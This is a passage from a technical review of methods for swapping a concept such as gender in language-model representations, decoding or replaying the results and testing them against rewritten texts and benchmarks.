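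The lean towards "he" probably comes from the decoder. Men are the subjects of 52% of the short biographies, and they outnumber women by much more on Wikipedia, the source of the first training set. A decoder that picks the most probable text can amplify a slight lean in its training data. If "he" had a probability of 52% for every erased vector, always choosing the more likely pronoun would put "he" in every biography.

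The gender isn't even consistent within a text. One biography decoded after LEACE begins "He has helped hundreds of people" and then calls the same person Diana. Another begins "She focuses her practice" and continues with "Mr. Robinson". Decoding an erased vector won't produce gender-neutral biographies, so anyone who needs them would do better to rewrite the text directly.

### What else the swap changed

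To find changes beyond pronouns, Avitan and colleagues compared how often each word $w$ occurs in the edited texts and in reconstructions of the same biographies without an edit:

$$\log \frac{p(w \mid \text{edited})}{p(w \mid \text{unedited})}.$$

The score is positive for words that the edit made more common. Words that the inverter always overuses should largely cancel out, because they appear on both sides of the comparison.

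After the male-to-female MiMiC swap, "ms" and "she's" rose most, and "maternal", "newborn", "geriatric" and "domestic" were among the 30 words with the largest increases. "Enterprise", "hardware" and "acoustic" were among the words that fell most. After the female-to-male swap, "developer", "managers" and "llp" (a type of law or accounting firm) rose, while "classrooms", "caring" and "lingerie" fell. The male-to-female swap also often replaced the title "Dr." with "Ms".

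These lists should be read with caution. A ratio gives rare words high scores, so a word that goes from no occurrences to five can outrank one that goes from 1,000 to 3,000. As a result, the lists contain fragments such as "kau" and "002412", and "veterinary" is among the words that rose for men. Avitan and colleagues find broad themes, such as care for women and authority for men, but they don't test whether these themes would also appear in a random selection of words. They also count "leaders" among the words associated with femininity after LEACE, even though it suggests authority.

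The individual examples are more convincing. One biography describes a man with "the professional credentials of MD". After a MiMiC+ swap, it describes a woman with the credentials "RN" (registered nurse). The licence number also changes, but only the change from doctor to nurse follows a stereotype.

The likely cause is that the map also carries over the difference in professions between the men and women in *Bias in Bios*. Fitting the map within each profession should reduce the problem, but Avitan and colleagues describe fitting it to men and women across all professions together.

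### Separating the inverter's errors from the edit's

One can try to find the cause of each change by comparing the original text, the unedited reconstruction, and the edited text. The difference between the first two is the inverter's error. The difference between the last two is, at first sight, the effect of the edit.

For example, in the unedited reconstruction of one biography, Dr. Ahn is certified by the American Board of Pediatrics. In the version decoded after a male-to-female swap, the certificate comes from the "American Academy of Nurse Practitioners in Pediatrics". The inverter preserved the doctor's certificate when the vector was unedited, so the change came from the swap.

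In another pair, a man has a doctorate from Penn State's "Smeath School of Business" before the swap, and a woman has one from its "Smeal School of Business" after it. The correct name is Smeal, so the error is in the unedited version. Swapping gender can't have supplied the correct name. The small change in the vector led the search to a different text, with different errors. Averaging over thousands of texts removes such accidents, but only if the inverter makes the same kinds of errors on edited vectors as on real ones. It may make more on edited vectors, because it wasn't trained on them.

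The comparison also doesn't show whether a stereotype comes from the swapped vector or from the decoder. Once the decoder has written "she", its training on biographies may make "RN" a more likely continuation than "MD", even if the vector still fits a doctor. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two sources of change.

A useful further control would be to move each vector the same distance in a random direction and decode it, which would show how much the text changes after any disturbance of that size. Another would be to rewrite the biography by hand or by rule, then encode and decode the rewritten text. If "MD" becomes "RN" there too, the decoder is causing the change.

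In *MUtE*, Saillenfest (2026) applied the second control to 628 biographies of under 32 tokens. The baselines were the mean shift and linear optimal transport, the map that MiMiC computes. Saillenfest's method, MUtE, reshapes the source group towards a standard normal distribution, here in four steps, and then runs the target group's steps backwards. The table shows how many of the gender words in the decoded texts, such as "he" or "Mrs", had the target gender, and how closely those texts matched the rewritten biographies.

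| Vector decoded | Gender words with the target gender | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Real counterfactual | 98% | 78.7 |
| Mean shift | 46% | 61.0 |
| Linear optimal transport | 65% | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 |
| Linear approximation of MUtE | 92% | 31.2 |

Given the right vector, the inverter almost always writes the right pronouns. It still loses about 21 BLEU points, which a better swap could not recover. Most of the wrong pronouns in the other rows must therefore come from the swapped vectors, or from the inverter working poorly on vectors unlike those of real texts. Linear optimal transport produced sentences such as one that begins "He received her BA". The method's 65% is not directly comparable with the 82% to 86% that human readers found for MiMiC, because one is a percentage of words and the other of whole texts, and the inverters were trained differently.

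Saillenfest argues that the two baselines score well on BLEU mainly because they change too little. That may be true, but it doesn't justify MUtE's low score. The decoded real counterfactuals have both the right pronouns and a high BLEU score, so a correct swap wouldn't have to change the rest of the text. In the "BA" example, MUtE changed all three pronouns to female ones, but it also moved Mercyhurst College from Pennsylvania to South Carolina and turned the town of "Eric" into a university.

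### Newer decoders

By late 2026, vec2text was still the usual choice. Saillenfest used it in September, and *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) used only vec2text to test current commercial encoders in November. Two newer decoders address its weaknesses, but only one has a published test on edited vectors.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduces ZSinvert, a method that does not require training an inverter for each encoder. An ordinary language model proposes next words, and the search keeps the partial texts whose vectors are closest to the target. Further rounds start from the best text so far, and a correction model that works for any encoder combines the results. ZSinvert still works with noise of 0.01 per coordinate, a level at which vec2text nearly fails. This tolerance could be useful for swapped vectors that differ slightly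 from the vectors of real text.

ZSinvert is much less exact than vec2text. On GTR vectors of 32-token passages, its score for overlapping words was 54 out of 100, whereas vec2text reached 99 on a different set of passages. So many changed words would make it hard to see the effect of a swap that should alter only a name and a few pronouns. Zhang and colleagues tested ZSinvert on the vectors of real texts, with and without noise, but not on vectors with edited concepts.

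*ctELM* (Ondov, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents the decoder that has handled edited vectors. A small network converts the vector of a clinical trial's abstract into a form that Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, can process as part of its prompt. The model then writes the abstract without a correction loop. The abstracts average 304 tokens, far longer than the texts vec2text handles well.

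Ondov and colleagues trained linear classifiers for the sex and age of a trial's participants and added multiples of the classifiers' directions to the vectors. A coefficient of about 1 or −1 changed the decoded abstracts completely to the requested group. Smaller coefficients gave a mixture, including trials that covered both sexes or mentioned neither. This is steering rather than a swap, because the researchers varied the strength and observed the result without rewritten abstracts for comparison.

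The texts were highly plausible. Two of the paper's authors, both medically trained, tried to tell real abstracts from ones that ctELM had decoded from the average of two vectors. They were wrong 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With the best version of vec2text, they were wrong 2% of the time. But neither plausibility nor perplexity measures how faithfully a text matches its vector. When ctELM reconstructed unedited abstracts, the vectors of its texts had an average similarity of 0.86 to the originals. This was better than the 0.82 of vec2text on the same abstracts, but far below the 0.99 that vec2text reaches on short passages.

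A better decoder can't restore details that the vector doesn't contain. Work on images avoids this problem by using the original as well as its vector. The method in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) first computes a separate code for whatever the representation leaves open, such as pose, layout and texture. It then decodes the edited representation together with the unchanged code, so the result is a changed version of the same picture rather than a new picture with the requested attribute. Vec2text has no such code. The nearest equivalent would be to start its correction loop from the original biography instead of a fresh guess, so that the starting text already contained the right dates and places. Morris and colleagues found that the starting text hardly affects how often the loop recovers a real text, but it could matter more for a swapped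 vector, which may fit several texts about equally well.

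## Generating counterfactual text with the same random choices

Decoding a swapped vector into text requires a second model, which adds its own errors. The alternative is to apply the swap inside a language model as it generates text. At each position, the model computes a vector, converts it into a probability for every possible next token, and samples a token according to those probabilities. The swap changes the probabilities and therefore the text.

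Random word choice makes the effect of a swap hard to see. Suppose a model referring to a lawyer gives "he" a probability of 0.6, "she" 0.3 and "they" 0.1. Two independent picks from these probabilities differ 54% of the time, even without a swap. If we generate one biography before the swap and another after it, we can't tell which differences came from the swap and which from chance. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues therefore keep the random part of each pick fixed and change only the model.

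### The Gumbel-max trick

To do this, they write the pick as a sum of two parts. Each token $v$ gets a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number $g_v$, and the model writes the token with the highest score:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_v\,(\log p_v + g_v).$$

If the random numbers are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly its original probability $p_v$. A computer can make a Gumbel number from a uniform random number $u$ between 0 and 1 as $-\log(-\log u)$. About nine in ten of these numbers lie between −1 and 4. The method works because it is equivalent to giving each token an alarm clock that goes off at random, at a rate proportional to the token's probability, and choosing the token whose clock rings first.

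All the randomness is now in the noise $g$. Suppose a swap from male to female changes the three probabilities to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The table shows the scores for two sets of noise.

| | he | she | they | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First noise | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | |
| Score before the swap | −0.31 | −0.70 | −1.30 | he |
| Score after the swap | −1.00 | −0.01 | −1.30 | she |
| Second noise | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | |
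| Score before the swap | 0.99 | −1.00 | −2.00 | he |
| Score after the swap | 0.30 | −0.31 | −2.00 | he |

Both sets of noise produce "he" before the swap, but only the first produces "she" afterwards. The second set favours "he" so strongly that it is still chosen at half its earlier probability.

### Inferring the noise behind an existing text

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, developed a similar method independently. They save the state of the random number generator while the model writes, so that they can reproduce the noise later. This works only for text that one has just generated. For a biography that already exists, Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise, which is the abduction step in Pearl's procedure. They run the unedited model on the text and do the following at each token:

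1. Draw the winning score from the Gumbel distribution.
2. Draw a score for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the token's log probability, allowing only values below the winning score.
3. Subtract each token's log probability from its score, which leaves the noise.

The edited model then generates text from the beginning, using the noise inferred for the original token at each position. If the new text is longer than the original, the extra tokens get fresh noise. Replaying the noise through the unedited model returns the original text word for word, which is a useful test of the code.

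Many sets of noise could have produced the same text, so one original has a distribution of counterfactuals. In the example, if all we know is that the original has "he", the swapped model produces "he" 50% of the time, "she" 46% and "they" 4%. Plain resampling from the swapped model would give 30%, 60% and 10%. A male pronoun in the counterfactual therefore doesn't show that the swap failed.

The inferred noise means less when a person wrote the text. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) use replay to rewrite students' work so that it earns a different score but stays close to the original. They change the prompt instead of the model's vectors. They point out that a language model assigns low probability to much student writing, so the noise mostly reflects how badly the model fits the text. For example, a word with a probability of one in a million needs noise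 of about 14 to be chosen, but that value is a poor measure of chance in the student's writing.

They also multiply the noise by a factor $\beta$ to control how closely the new text follows the old. On longer essays, replay raised similarity to the original from 0.22 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 means identical, but lowered agreement between the requested score and an automatic grader's score from 0.61 to 0.40. On shorter summaries, similarity rose only from 0.32 to 0.39 and agreement hardly changed. They set $\beta$ to 0.05 for the essays and 0.1 for the summaries. With fresh noise, values this small would make the model write its most probable token almost every time. The resulting text may be good teaching material, but estimating what the model would have written under ordinary sampling requires $\beta = 1$.

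### What the gender swap changed

Ravfogel and colleagues used replay to look for side effects of several edits, including a MiMiC swap from male to female in GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. They fitted the swap at layer 16 on 15,000 pairs of professors' biographies and applied it to every token the model generated.

They first tested it on text that mostly had nothing to do with gender. They took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences and had the unedited model continue each for up to 25 tokens. They then inferred the noise and replayed it through the edited model. A precise gender swap should leave most of these continuations unchanged.

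The gender swap also changed unrelated text. The paper prints five randomly chosen pairs of continuations for each edit, and the gender swap changed all five in both models. One GPT2-XL continuation describes a species found in "parts of South America" and named after a Spanish poet. After the swap, the species lives in "parts of southern South America", and the next sentence is about its colour. Another edit, MEMIT, alters a few of the model's weights to change a single fact, such as the city the Louvre is in. It changed only one of the five printed continuations. Over all 500, the edit distance, which measures how much of one text would have to change to get the other, was 10–15%. Replaying the same random choices can therefore leave unrelated text nearly intact when the edit is narrow enough.

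Small effects add up quickly, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. If a swap changed the choice at 5% of positions, 72% of 25-token continuations would contain at least one change, and after the first change the model is continuing a different text. Inserting a word also puts the replay out of step. Once the model has inserted "southern", each later piece of noise applies to the word before the one it came from. Some of the divergence may therefore come from the way replay works rather than from the swap's effect on meaning. None of the experiments controls for this with a random edit of the same size.

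The biographies are a harder test, since there the swap is supposed to change something. Five randomly chosen GPT2-XL pairs show the wrong things changing:

- Four of the five people moved to another university. Jonathan Fleischmann also moved from education to microbiology.
- None of the five swapped texts contains a female pronoun. Four use "he" or "his", including one whose original had "she".
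- All five kept their names and academic ranks, probably because these were part of the prompt.

A male first name makes "he" likely whatever the swap does, so the pronoun results may look worse here than they would with a neutral prompt. The map may also fit poorly, because Ravfogel and colleagues computed it from vectors averaged over each biography but applied it to single tokens. Five examples are too few to establish a rate.

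In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) repeated the gender swap in GPT2-XL, using the first eight tokens of 250 biographies as prompts, and had a classifier identify the profession in each text. With replayed noise, the most probable profession changed in 40% of cases.

### Other noise gives other counterfactuals

Using Gumbel noise is a choice, because a model's probabilities fit more than one kind of noise, just as the same group statistics fit both a shift and a reflection. For example, another standard way to sample is to lay the three pronouns end to end on a line from 0 to 1, give each a length equal to its probability, and pick a random point on the line. The order of the pronouns is arbitrary, but it changes the counterfactuals. If the order is "he", "she", "they", an original with "he" becomes "she" 50% of the time and never "they".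 If the order is "he", "they", "she", it becomes "she" 33% of the time and "they" 17%.

*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) gives a starker example with only two possible outputs. Two noise models fit the same probabilities, but the output is certain to change under one and certain to stay the same under the other.

The first of Ravfogel and colleagues' two replies is a uniqueness result. If each token has a fixed score plus independent noise from one common distribution, and the model picks the token with the highest total, then with more than two tokens, only Gumbel noise gives the model's probabilities. Anyone who assumes tokens are picked this way must therefore accept Gumbel noise, but the assumption comes from theories of human choice, and the computer running the model needn't work that way.

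Second, Gumbel noise has a property called counterfactual stability. A new token can replace the original only if the edit raised the new token's probability relative to the original's. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a model that picks "A" when "A" has a probability of 0.6 and "B" has 0.4. If an edit raises the probability of "A" to 0.7, the replay must pick "A" again. They also warn that stability can fail if the model samples only from its most probable tokens, as many deployed models do.

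Beckers objects that stability builds in a preference for texts similar to the original. In his view, the general way to find out what the model might have written is to run it again, while replay answers a narrower question about outputs that stay close to the original. He makes this argument for changes to the prompt and leaves edits inside the model for later work, but his point about closeness also applies to those edits.

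Closeness to the original text is mostly an advantage when judging a swap, because the aim is to isolate what the edit changed. But a detail may have survived because replay makes survival more likely, so its survival is weak evidence that the swap is precise. The first word that changes is more informative. The text before it is the same for both models, so the swap itself must have made the new word more likely relative to the word it replaced. Later words also depend on the changed text before them, so the same inference doesn't hold for them.

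### Holding a description fixed instead

Another problem, raised by Pona and colleagues, is that the same token can mean different things in different contexts. In their example, a player in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In a second scene, the player meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Replaying the noise from the first scene makes option 2 more likely again, even though it is now the reckless choice instead of the cautious one. In a biography, replay likewise favours the words that originally appeared at each position, whether or not they still describe the same career.

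Their method, abstract counterfactuals, keeps a high-level description of the text instead of its tokens. For biographies, the description can be the person's profession:

1. A classifier reads the original text and assigns a profession, such as journalist. The method infers the noise behind this label and ignores the noise behind the individual words.
2. It uses that noise to work out how likely each profession is under the swapped model.
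3. It generates many continuations with the swapped model and picks among them, giving more weight to those whose professions are likely according to step 2.

They compared this with token-level replay on the same 250 biographies. In one version, the description was one of the 28 professions in *Bias in Bios*. In the other, GPT-4o-mini read the generated texts, wrote a list of topics and assigned each text to one.

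| | Profession: abstract | Profession: token-level | Topic: abstract | Topic: token-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable description changed | 4% | 40% | 12% | 38% |
| Original description more likely than under plain resampling | 98% | 59% | 98% | 73% |

The 59% is perhaps the more damaging result for token-level replay, because it means that in about four in ten cases, replaying the noise made the original profession no more likely than sampling afresh from the swapped model would have.

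The low rates for abstract counterfactuals are less impressive than they look, because the method picks texts by their labels and the measure checks those labels, apparently with the same classifier. The 4% therefore mainly confirms that the selection works. The classifier also makes mistakes (its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.85). In the paper's example, token-level replay turns a male reporter into a woman with a law degree who edits a weekly column and writes for news sites. The classifier labels her an attorney, which counts against token-level replay, though most readers would probably call her a journalist.

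Pona and colleagues found similar proportions of male and female pronouns with both methods, so keeping the original's profession seems to bring back the original's gender only rarely. This result doesn't show that either method changes gender reliably.

The abstract version of the same example is about a Ms. Williams, who has reported "from Israel and Moscow, and on eight continents". She is still a journalist, but the text no longer mentions the original journalist's stories for the *News of the World* or the website he founded. The method preserves only the information in the label. Two journalists whose biographies began with the same eight tokens would get the same distribution of counterfactuals, however different their careers were.

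Users of the method therefore have to decide what the label should contain. Fixing the profession suits a direct swap, but for a total swap it would remove an effect they want to see. A more detailed label would preserve more about the person but require more samples, since the swapped model has to produce enough texts that match it. The sampling already took about four hours per configuration on one GPU. The objection about noise also still applies, because the label needs a noise model, and a different noise model could give different counterfactuals.

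## Testing a swap against real counterfactuals

A probe can confirm that a swapped representation looks female, but the representation of any other woman's biography would pass the same check. To test whether a swap gives the right counterpart for a particular text, one can first run checks that need only the swap's formula, then compare the swapped representations with those of rewritten texts, and finally check whether the swapped representations lie where real ones do.

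### Swapping there and back

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, turned three axioms of Pearl's theory into tests. If $f(h, c, c')$ is the swap of a representation $h$ from value $c$ to value $c'$, the axioms are:

- Composition: setting the concept to the value it already has changes nothing, so $f(h, c, c) = h$.
- Reversibility: swapping there and back returns the original, so $f(f(h, c, c'), c', c) = h$.
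- Effectiveness: the result has the target value. In practice, a classifier has to judge this.

Composition and reversibility are measured by the distance between the original and the result, and the edit is repeated several times so that small errors add up.

The two-dimensional example shows how reversible the swaps are. The source group has mean (−1, 0) and the target group has mean (1, 0). The second coordinate measures how technical the wording is, and it varies more in the target group.

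| Swap | Text at (−1.5, 1) moves to | Swapping back gives |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | (0.5, 1) | (−1.5, 1) |
| MiMiC | (0.5, 2) | (−1.5, 1) |
| Plain reflection | (1.5, 1) | (−1.5, 1) |
| Regression swap | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| AlterRep with $\alpha = 4$ | (6, 1) | (−24, 1) |

The mean shift, MiMiC and reflection pass the reversibility test because the return map is the exact inverse. AlterRep at this strength fails because it multiplies the component by four each time, so swapping back does not restore the original. The regression swap also fails, because it replaces a text's position along the concept direction with a typical one and loses the original position. It fails composition too, unless one skips texts that already have the requested value.

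The failed round trip is not necessarily a fault, because a swap has to be reversible only if the text and its concept value determine the counterfactual exactly. Monteiro and colleagues say that this is hard to establish in most real cases, and the causal model behind the regression swap assumes that the text and concept value don't fully determine the counterfactual.

Passing the tests is weak evidence too. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) notes that a useless model that always returns its input gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility. Such a model fails on effectiveness, but other bad swaps pass all three tests. In the example, replacing every $h$ with $-h$ exchanges the group means and undoes itself when repeated, but it also turns the most technical text into the plainest. A probe for technicality would catch this, but only if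 someone had labeled technicality. Even then, the tests couldn't show whether the mean shift or the reflection is right, because each is the correct counterfactual in some causal model.

The round trip is more useful for testing a whole system than for testing a formula. Suppose the system guesses each text's value from the nearest group mean. After a mean shift, about 16% of the source texts are still nearer the source mean, so the system wouldn't move them back.

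When a concept has three or more values, one can also swap a text through a third value and compare the result with the direct swap. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) recommends this test of path independence as a stricter form of composition. The mean shift passes. The regression swap also passes, because its result depends only on the part of the vector it leaves unchanged. MiMiC generally fails unless the groups' covariances have the same axes, because stretching along one set of axes and then another usually adds a rotation.

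With two concepts, such as gender and race, the order of the swaps shouldn't matter if each swap holds the other concept fixed. Two mean shifts always give the same result in either order, but two reflections along different directions do so only if the directions are perpendicular.

Lemberger and Saillenfest ran a more concrete check on word vectors. They took words chosen for their intuitive gender, swapped the gender in each vector, and looked up the nearest other word. "Cowboys" became "cowgirls" and vice versa. But "garcon" (boy) became "fille" (girl or daughter), and swapping "fille" gave "fils" (son) instead of "garcon". "Feminist", which has no real counterpart, became "marxist".

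### Comparing predictions on template texts

The next test compares the swapped representation of a text with the representation of a rewritten version of that text. Lemberger and Saillenfest built EEEC+, a dataset of 40,000 two-sentence texts, for this test. Each text describes a person in one of five moods: joy, fear, sadness, anger or neutral. An adjective determines the mood, and a first name, sometimes with pronouns, indicates gender and race. To make a real counterfactual for gender, a program replaces "Heidi" and "her" with, for example, "Hugh" and "him", and leaves everything else unchanged.

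They trained linear classifiers on either balanced or correlated data to predict mood from BERT vectors. Mood is unrelated to gender in the balanced data, while in the correlated data 80% of the joyful texts but only 20% of the others are about women. They built a similar pair of datasets for race, with three values, and tested every classifier on balanced texts.

The size of an effect is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of predicted probabilities, which is 0 if the predictions are identical and at most 1. The true effect uses the predictions from the original text and the rewritten text, while the estimated effect replaces the latter with predictions from the swapped representation.

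| | Gender, balanced | Gender, correlated | Race, balanced | Race, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mood predicted for swapped and rewritten | 82.66% | 71.83% | 82.86% | 73.88% |
| Same gender or race predicted | 93.89% | 95.01% | 92.30% | 91.15% |
| True effect | 0.159 | 0.225 | 0.161 | 0.192 |
| Estimated effect | 0.013 | 0.280 | 0.020 | 0.211 |
| Distance between predictions for swapped and rewritten | 0.158 | 0.237 | 0.161 | 0.228 |

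The swap does well at changing the concept itself (second row). On correlated data, it also gets the average size of the effect roughly right. Lemberger and Saillenfest conclude that swapped representations can be used in place of real counterfactuals when the classifier is biased.

The last row is less encouraging when compared with making no edit. Without an edit, the distance between the predictions for a text and its rewritten version is the true effect. For gender on balanced data, the distance is 0.159 without an edit and 0.158 with the swap. On correlated data, it is 0.225 without an edit and 0.237 with the swap, and for race the figures are 0.192 and 0.228. So on average the swap brought the mood predictions no closer to those for the rewritten texts, and on correlated data it moved them slightly further away.

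The agreement rates of 82.66% and 71.83% also lack a baseline from unedited texts. The adjective determines the mood and doesn't change when a text is rewritten, so even unedited texts might often get the same prediction as their rewritten versions.

Lemberger and Saillenfest suspect that a small share of bad swaps spoils the averages. They ranked the texts by how closely the predictions for the swapped and rewritten versions agreed. For gender on correlated data, the correlation between estimated and true effects was above 0.75 among the best 66% of texts and above 0.5 among the best 91%. But choosing the texts with the smallest errors tends to raise the correlation. It also requires the rewritten texts, so someone who has only the swap can't tell which texts to trust.

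### Why the swap misses the effect on balanced data

The gap between the estimate of 0.013 and the true effect of 0.159 may be less serious than it looks, because this measure of effect can never be negative, so random changes don't cancel out. If a rewrite shifted 0.16 of probability from one other mood to joy in half the texts, and from joy to one other mood in the other half, the average effect would be 0.16 even though gender had no consistent influence.

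Replacing "Heidi" with "Hugh" in the text changes the gender, but it can also shift BERT's vector in many other directions, because each name can have its own associations. Swapping gender in the representation changes the vector along only one direction, and a classifier trained on balanced data has little reason to give that direction any weight.

The results for race support this explanation. A rewrite for race changes only the name, while a rewrite for gender also changes any pronouns. The true effects on balanced data are still almost equal, at 0.161 and 0.159.

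The missed effect is also unlikely to be a constant preference for one gender. The men's and women's vectors have the same mean outside the direction that the swap changes, so any changes the rewrites make outside that direction should roughly cancel out in a linear classifier's average scores. The effect could still be real but depend on the sentence, for instance if a woman's name made angry sentences look sadder and joyful ones happier.

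To help distinguish these explanations, one could replace "Heidi" with "Claire", another woman's name, as a control and measure how much the predictions change. If they changed by about 0.15, the swap's estimate of almost zero would be close to the true effect of gender. Averaging signed changes for each mood would help too, because random changes would then cancel out.

### Human-edited restaurant reviews

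Templates produce exact counterfactuals, but the texts are unnatural. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) instead asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews. In each edit, they changed one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or not mentioned, and left the rest alone. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster" becomes "Terrible lobster", while the comments on the nice decor and the rude waiter stay the same. The dataset has 15,089 texts, including the original reviews.

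Five other workers labelled the aspects of each text, and five rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of cases, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the goal of the edit. The workers who made the edits often had to rewrite much of the review to achieve that, so the changes are not minimal.

The test measures how well a method predicts the change in a classifier's output when a review is edited. The classifier gives a probability for each of the five star ratings. The true effect of the edit is a list of five numbers, the edited review's probabilities minus the original's. Abraham and colleagues compare this list with the method's estimate in three ways. The cosine distance compares only the directions of the two lists, the norm difference compares only their sizes, and the L2 distance is the straight-line distance between them.

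Suppose an edit really moves 60 percentage points of probability from one star to five stars. The table shows three possible estimates.

| Estimated change | Cosine distance | Norm difference | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points from one star to five | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 60 points from one star to four | 0.50 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 60 points from five stars to one | 2 | 0 | 1.70 |

The norm difference can be zero even when the estimate points in exactly the wrong direction. The L2 distance favours cautious estimates. None of the measures accounts for four stars being close to five.

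Abraham and colleagues found that a simple baseline beat most of the explanation methods they tested. The baseline finds another real review whose aspects match those of the edited review, and uses the classifier's output for that review instead. Lemberger and Saillenfest later compared this baseline with their regression swap.

| | Random guess | Matched real review | Regression swap |
|---|---|---|---|
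| Cosine distance | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Norm difference | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| L2 distance | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The swap has the lower L2 distance because it estimates the size of the effect better, not its direction. Its advantage of 0.10 is no larger than the variation between runs, since the standard deviations over ten runs were 0.14 for the matched reviews and 0.10 for the swap. The baseline was also weaker than it could have been, because the classifier that chose the matches was right about an aspect only 68% of the time on average. Lemberger and Saillenfest say that the original classifier was better.

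Both cosine distances are close to 1.00, the value for random guessing, so neither method predicts well which star ratings become more likely for an individual review. The estimates are much better when averaged over many reviews. The next table gives the average change in the predicted rating, in stars, when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Human edit | Regression swap | Matched real review |
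|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.83 | 2.15 | 1.87 |
| Service | 1.36 | 2.02 | 1.46 |
| Ambiance | 1.24 | 1.73 | 1.33 |
| Noise | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The swap overstates the effect of service by almost half, probably because diners who praise the service also tend to praise the food, so the difference between the two groups of reviews includes both. The classifier may also contribute to the error. Lemberger and Saillenfest fine-tuned the BERT model to predict the overall rating, so its vectors may separate good reviews from bad ones more clearly than good service from bad.

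Matched reviews avoid much of this error because they hold the other aspects fixed, as far as the aspect classifier can recognise them. The reviews also differ from the original in many other ways, but these differences largely average out. But when an aspect changed to "not mentioned", the swap's average was closer to the human edits in six of eight comparisons. For estimating an average effect, matching is therefore the better first choice if the question is about positive and negative values, and a swap is the better first choice if it is about removing an opinion.

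### Newer benchmarks

A more recent benchmark, LIBERTy (January 2026), contains the synthetic job applications discussed earlier under total swaps, as well as nurses' interviews and descriptions of symptoms. Toker and colleagues tested matching, edits by a language model, attribution scores and erasure with LEACE, but no representation swap.

They ran LEACE only on the symptoms, because a symptom can be absent, whereas no value in the dataset corresponds to an interview with gender erased. Its average error was 0.65, against 0.36 for the best matching method. LEACE correctly ordered the effects of two concept changes 46% of the time, slightly worse than the roughly 50% expected from guessing, while the best matching method did so 75% of the time. A swap replaces one value with another, so testing swaps on the other two datasets would be an obvious next step.

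Saillenfest's 2026 comparison of decoded biographies tested swaps against rewritten texts, but it measured the wording of the decoded texts, not how a classifier responds to the vectors.

### Whether swapped vectors resemble real ones

A classifier or language model has learned only from vectors that real texts produce. If a swap produces a vector unlike these, the model's response may tell us little about the concept. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common kinds of edit, including one based on mean differences, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. For all three, the edited vectors were further from the natural ones than natural vectors were from each other. The researchers measured this with the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another.

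An unnatural vector produced by a swap isn't always harmful. If the next layer multiplies the vector by a matrix $M$, and the edit adds an unnatural component $v$ with $Mv = 0$, the layer's output stays the same. In harmful cases, the vector activates parts of the network that natural vectors never reach. The model may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. For example, a classifier might change its prediction from surgeon to nurse because the swapped vector is unusual, and an auditor would mistake this for gender bias.

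One way to check for unusual vectors is the Mahalanobis distance, which *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, computes for edited vectors:

$$D = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}.$$

$D$ measures how far a vector is from the mean of the natural vectors, relative to how much they vary in that direction. By default, the library flags a vector if $D$ is above 2. With 768 coordinates, that threshold would flag almost every real vector, because $D$ is typically about $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$ even for vectors from the group itself. A threshold based on real vectors not used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ is safer.

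The Mahalanobis distance also uses only the mean and the covariance, which MiMiC matches by construction, so it can't detect when the vectors of swapped texts land in a gap between two clusters, such as one of scientific journals and one of fan sites. Measuring the distance to the nearest real vectors would reveal these cases.

Even a perfect score doesn't show that a swap is correct. Replacing the vector for each man's biography with the vector for a randomly chosen woman's biography would produce only real vectors, all with the target gender, but they would describe the wrong people.

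A correct swap can also fail a test that compares the swapped vectors with real ones. Suppose again that 20% of the men's biographies and 5% of the women's are about surgeons. After a direct swap, 20% of the men's swapped vectors should still describe surgeons, so their distribution should differ from that of the women's vectors. A better test compares the swapped vectors with those of women in the same occupation, or with the vectors of biographies rewritten to change the gender.

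### The manifold constraint hypothesis

One can try to avoid unnatural vectors while editing, instead of checking for them afterwards. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) assume that natural representations lie near a manifold, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. Their manifold constraint hypothesis is that, of two edits that change the target concept equally, the one that stays on this surface does less damage to other concepts.

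Their method, MANCE, erases a concept in small steps:

1. Train a nonlinear probe for the concept and find the direction in which its prediction changes fastest.
2. Find the natural vectors nearest to the one being edited and work out the main directions in which they vary.
3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along those main directions, with more weight on those in which the neighbours vary more.
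4. Subtract a multiple of the vector's component along the resulting direction, chosen so that the vector moves at most a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours.

The method repeats this for 60 rounds and retrains the probe every eight rounds. The best version, MANCE++, first removes differences between the groups' means and the largest differences between their covariances.

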